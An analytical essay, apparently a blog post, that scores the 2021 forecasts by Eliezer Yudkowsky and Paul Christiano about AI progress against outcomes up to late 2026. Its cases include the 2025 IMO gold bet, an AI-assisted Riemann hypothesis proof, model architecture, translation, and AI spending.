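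Christiano usually meant problem 6 by "the hardest problem". Problem 3 would count instead in years when problem 6 was geometry, or when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, because geometry and algebra might be easier for machines than for people. The second exception applied in 2024. Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, an algebra problem that only five contestants solved, but failed on problem 3, which was combinatorics. The result therefore did not count against Christiano's 4% forecast.

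Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave stricter terms for conceding, which appear on the page of the play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept proofs in ordinary language or in a formal computer language, but with no partial credit. The system had to keep to the contest's limit of four and a half hours a day, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems or run a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

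Yudkowsky and Christiano had described the deadline differently, though the difference did not affect the outcome. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the 2025 Olympiad. When traders asked whether a newer model could win the bet by taking the 2024 exam, Christiano replied in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge only on the 2025 Olympiad.

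### July 2025

Two companies reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025. According to its statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), an experimental language model solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary English. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

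Google DeepMind announced the same score on the Monday. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the Olympiad had certified Google's result, but that OpenAI had not officially entered. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both systems scored 35 points, which was the threshold for gold that year and better than about 92% of contestants. Neither system solved problem 6.

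The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the conditions. A team of students would do much better if its leader gave them hints, let them work together, or submitted only their best answers. Google had given its model some general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. The warning matters a lot for comparing the two companies' models, but less for the bet, because Christiano had already said what help he would allow.

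A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, "with Paul confirming".

### How far one result should move anyone

The credit each forecaster earns depends on the ratio of their probabilities for what happened. Here it is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

Someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally reliable on questions like this should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. Someone who had given Yudkowsky a 20% chance of being the better guide should raise that to 33%. A factor of two is one bit of evidence, the amount Christiano had promised Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

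Both men had thought gold unlikely, though. Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. When the market opened in February 2022, one trader described betting its price down from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% would have given gold 2.5 times the probability that Yudkowsky did, a larger ratio than the one between his forecast and Christiano's.

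The factor of two also compares Christiano and Yudkowsky as forecasters of mathematical AI rather than comparing their theories of takeoff. One commenter on the bet thought a fair update would be nearer 1.05 than 2. Christiano largely agreed, because he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours. Suppose that switching from Christiano's theory to Yudkowsky's would have raised a forecaster's probability only from 11% to 12%, and that the rest of the gap came from guesses about Olympiad problems. The result would then favour Yudkowsky's theory by a factor of 1.09.

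Christiano had noted that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem-proving. He added that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate and that theorem-proving had little economic importance. Still, he said beforehand that a win for Yudkowsky might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That would multiply the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the bet itself justifies. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on gradual scaling.

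How the AIs reached gold gives some support to each side. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had pursued an idea few people believed in, which is how Yudkowsky expects breakthroughs to happen. But Google reached the same score in the same week by a somewhat different method, so the result did not depend on one team's secret. Progress was also fairly gradual, although the date surprised Christiano. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of that year's gold threshold, though they had taken longer than the rules allow. Going from 28 to 35 means solving one more problem.

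Christiano, who had competed at the Olympiad, blamed his low number partly on a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines. He thought the larger reason was that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem-prover would win in a lucky year, and doubted that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. He was wrong about which kind of system would win, but problem 6 in 2025 was a hard, unusual combinatorics problem, and both models failed on it.

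Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, also underestimated mathematical AI. In 2021 he forecast that by July 2025 the best AI would score 30% on MATH, a collection of school competition problems far easier than the Olympiad's, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Commentators disagreed about how much the medal revealed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that AI could already solve problems of this difficulty, since a Google model had solved a medium-hard one from the American olympiad that May. A reader of OpenAI's announcement noted that, on one rating of difficulty, no Olympiad in the previous 20 years had included five problems this manageable. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treated the methods as the important news, because general-purpose language models had succeeded at a task that researchers had expected to require specialised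 systems. Both points seem right. The easy exam makes the medal a noisy measure of ability, but it is still significant that general-purpose models won it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky and Christiano also gave numbers for a much harder piece of mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the chat of 22 to 24 September 2021 with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof before any large AI-driven growth in the world economy would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year.

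Yudkowsky gave about a 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world if the end was a relatively long way off, and 40% if it was within about five years, because people might not get round to it.

In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis when world output growth was far below 7% a year. The five years had passed, so 65% is the fairer figure to use for Yudkowsky. If the proof counts as automated, the ratio is 0.65 / 0.33, or about 2 in his favour again. With his lower figure, it is 1.2.

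Both this result and the Olympiad result reflect the same fact, that AI got good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, so the second adds much less evidence than the first. Multiplying the two factors of two to give Yudkowsky four to one would therefore be a mistake. Christiano also said at the time that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not surprise him much. He thought growth of 7% would come fairly late, which left plenty of time for a proof to come first.

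Christiano had said he would worry that Yudkowsky was right if there was a mismatch between what AI could do and its economic effect. An AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis while the economy grows at a normal pace is a fair example. But Christiano had also said he would worry if the AI industry grew slowly, and it has grown extremely fast.

### Passing through the human range

On 21 September Yudkowsky made what he called a weak general prediction. He expected the time between AI first managing a narrow task and the point when it "blew past upper end of human ability" to keep getting shorter, as he thought it had from chess to Go.

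Progress in mathematics supports him. In 2021 the best language models solved about 7% of the MATH problems. Google's Minerva solved about half in mid-2022, a respectable score for an ordinary student. AI reached Olympiad gold three years later and proved the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months after that. No mathematician had proved it in more than 150 years, though one proof doesn't make AI better than the best mathematicians at everything. AI went from Minerva's level to the proof in less than five years. In chess and Go, as Christiano pointed out, the step from strong amateur to best in the world took decades.

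However, Christiano had accepted this forecast in advance. He welcomed the question, offered to estimate how long AI would take to get from the level of the median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist, and said he expected such transitions to take years rather than decades. Both men can claim the trend as support for their own views, as Yudkowsky had worried they would.

### GPT-3's successors

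Christiano mainly forecast that models would improve smoothly from GPT-3 to human level, because he thought GPT-3 was not missing a "core of generality". He also expected coding assistants to improve step by step. METR's time horizons show steady, though very fast, progress on software tasks, and coding tools have advanced through many intermediate versions, from completing lines to carrying out whole jobs. This matches Christiano's forecast, but Yudkowsky had also said that measured trends would probably continue. It is harder to settle whether models are still missing something, since Yudkowsky thinks the missing part would become visible only near the end.

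Yudkowsky's closest equivalent forecast was about GPT-6. Christiano had described a relaxed version of the Turing test, in which a person talks to an AI for an hour to judge whether it is as smart as a human, without trying to unmask it. Yudkowsky thought "GPT-6 or its kin" might pass, "by fooling the humans more than by being smart". He also predicted that GPT-6 would have at least one major architectural difference from GPT-3, which he would have rated in advance as bigger than a change of normalisation.

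OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 by November 2026. Nobody set an official version of the test, but an examiner who isn't looking for a machine would struggle to fail systems of this generation. Yudkowsky's remark about fooling people has held up less well, because producing a correct proof of a famous theorem takes more than fooling people.

The architectural forecast is hard to check because OpenAI stopped publishing the designs of its main models, starting with GPT-4. Three changes to language models are publicly known, and Yudkowsky had given a view on something like each of them in 2021.

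- **Longer context.** Yudkowsky's threshold for a big change was 100 times as much text. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could take in about a million tokens at once, roughly 500 times as many as GPT-3.
- **Mixture of experts.** He had been tempted to call this a small change. In a note added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern Branwen wrote that the versions in use by 2025 were scarcely recognisable as relatives of those from 2021.
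- **Reinforcement learning on long reasoning.** OpenAI credited this for its Olympiad result. The model tries out chains of reasoning and learns from the ones that succeed. It resembles one of Christiano's five proposals, random internal actions trained by their results, which Yudkowsky had said sounded large.

On that evidence, Yudkowsky's forecast was probably right, although it only required a change bigger than a new normalisation method, which is an easy condition to meet. The reasoning models also fit Christiano's forecast, because he had allowed for a change in the training loss, and reinforcement learning changes what a model is trained to achieve. The two men had agreed on so much beforehand that the outcome does little to show whose view was more accurate.

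Yudkowsky and Christiano also made similar forecasts about when an AI would pass a full Turing test, and nobody has yet tested them. Christiano described a test in which a skilled judge tries to tell the AI from a fairly smart person and gets several rounds to learn what works. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to pass before the end of the world as we know it, and Christiano did not expect it before world output had doubled in four years. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes and the judges were not specialists.

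### Translation

Yudkowsky's most specific guess about language models concerned translation, though he gave no date for it. In the comments he wrote that GPT-3 produced text so well that it must contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, and that developers just hadn't found the right way to train it. He thought "170B weights is probably enough", where ten times as many might have seemed necessary, and that no big architectural change would be needed. He also suspected that people would later see that the computing power used in 2020 had been sufficient.

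The guess about size looks right. In the 2024 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition, a 70-billion-parameter system from the company Unbabel was among the best, though the organisers judged that translation was still not solved. The claim about computing power is unproven, because newer models of this size train on far more text. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 20 times as much computing power as GPT-3.

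Christiano replied that fairly good translation from a model of GPT-3's size would not surprise him, so the forecast fits both views. Yudkowsky had made a related point about the economy on 14 September, in his exchange with Christiano. He wrote that flawless translation might come years before human-level AI, but that language is not the only barrier to trade or to hiring people abroad. Translation has since become much better, so far without an obvious rise in world economic growth, which Christiano would also have expected from a single application.

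### Spending and Nvidia

On 21 September, Yudkowsky said that if spending on particular AI megaprojects passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to think the world looked at least a little like the one Christiano described. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano's view by a factor of about 20. Christiano, who had already seen Yudkowsky's figure, estimated that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip factories and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion. In 2022 he added that he did not expect anyone to spend that much on training a single model until after the main danger had arrived.

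Whether an AI project has passed Yudkowsky's $50 billion threshold depends on what counts as a project. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and others announced Stargate, a plan to spend ten times that amount, $500 billion, on data centres over four years. But a few days after his first statement, Yudkowsky described the threshold as $50 billion "invested in a model". Data centres train many models and also serve customers, so a single model costs far less. Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that models costing about $1 billion were in training.

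The scale of the industry is nevertheless closer to what Christiano described. This is modest evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky said his own view did not rule out such spending and that he could imagine it happening years before the end.

Christiano also expected a fall in the markup charged by Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% in the year to January 2025. This error does not support Yudkowsky's view, because a chipmaker's margin depends on its competitors and on how quickly demand outruns supply, and surging demand for AI chips does not suggest that the economy is ignoring AI.

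| Forecast | Position by late 2026 | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: Yudkowsky 16%, Christiano 8% | Happened | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
| Riemann hypothesis before 7% growth: Yudkowsky 40–65%, Christiano 33% | Happened | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
| Yudkowsky: ever shorter passages through the human range | True of mathematics | Neither |
| Christiano: GPT-3's line glides up to human level | Steady so far; the missing core is still in dispute | Christiano's, slightly |
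| Christiano: coding assistants improve step by step | Happened | Neither |
| Yudkowsky: GPT-6 passes an "are you smart?" test after a major architectural change | Probably true, but with no official test or published design | Neither |
| Yudkowsky: a GPT-3-sized model can translate superbly | Right about size, unproven about computing power | Neither |
| Yudkowsky: spending past $50 billion would favour Christiano | Passed for planned projects, not for a single known model | Christiano's, slightly |
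| Christiano: Nvidia's markup erodes | It rose | Neither |

### Looking back

By the time the Olympiad bet was settled, some readers had trouble remembering what it was meant to test. One wrote under Christiano's post that they had lost track of the models behind the disagreement, and that they thought people had confused long timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The distinction is important for scoring the bet because AI can arrive early and still arrive gradually. An early gold medal is evidence that powerful AI will come sooner, and Christiano had said in advance that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

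Branwen, who had argued in 2021 that nobody could predict abilities from a trend line, later graded some of his own forecasts. In May 2022 he had suggested that automated theorem-proving might be near a "phase transition", a forecast that looks good given what followed. In the same essay he had expected the biggest technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, which he later called his most important mistake. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its rivals rushed to catch up.

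According to Branwen, ChatGPT was only a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient website, and nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular it would be. A small technical change had a huge effect, as Yudkowsky says can happen. But the underlying model had improved gradually, and the timing of the jump depended on a decision about when and how to release it. Christiano had allowed for jumps of this kind.
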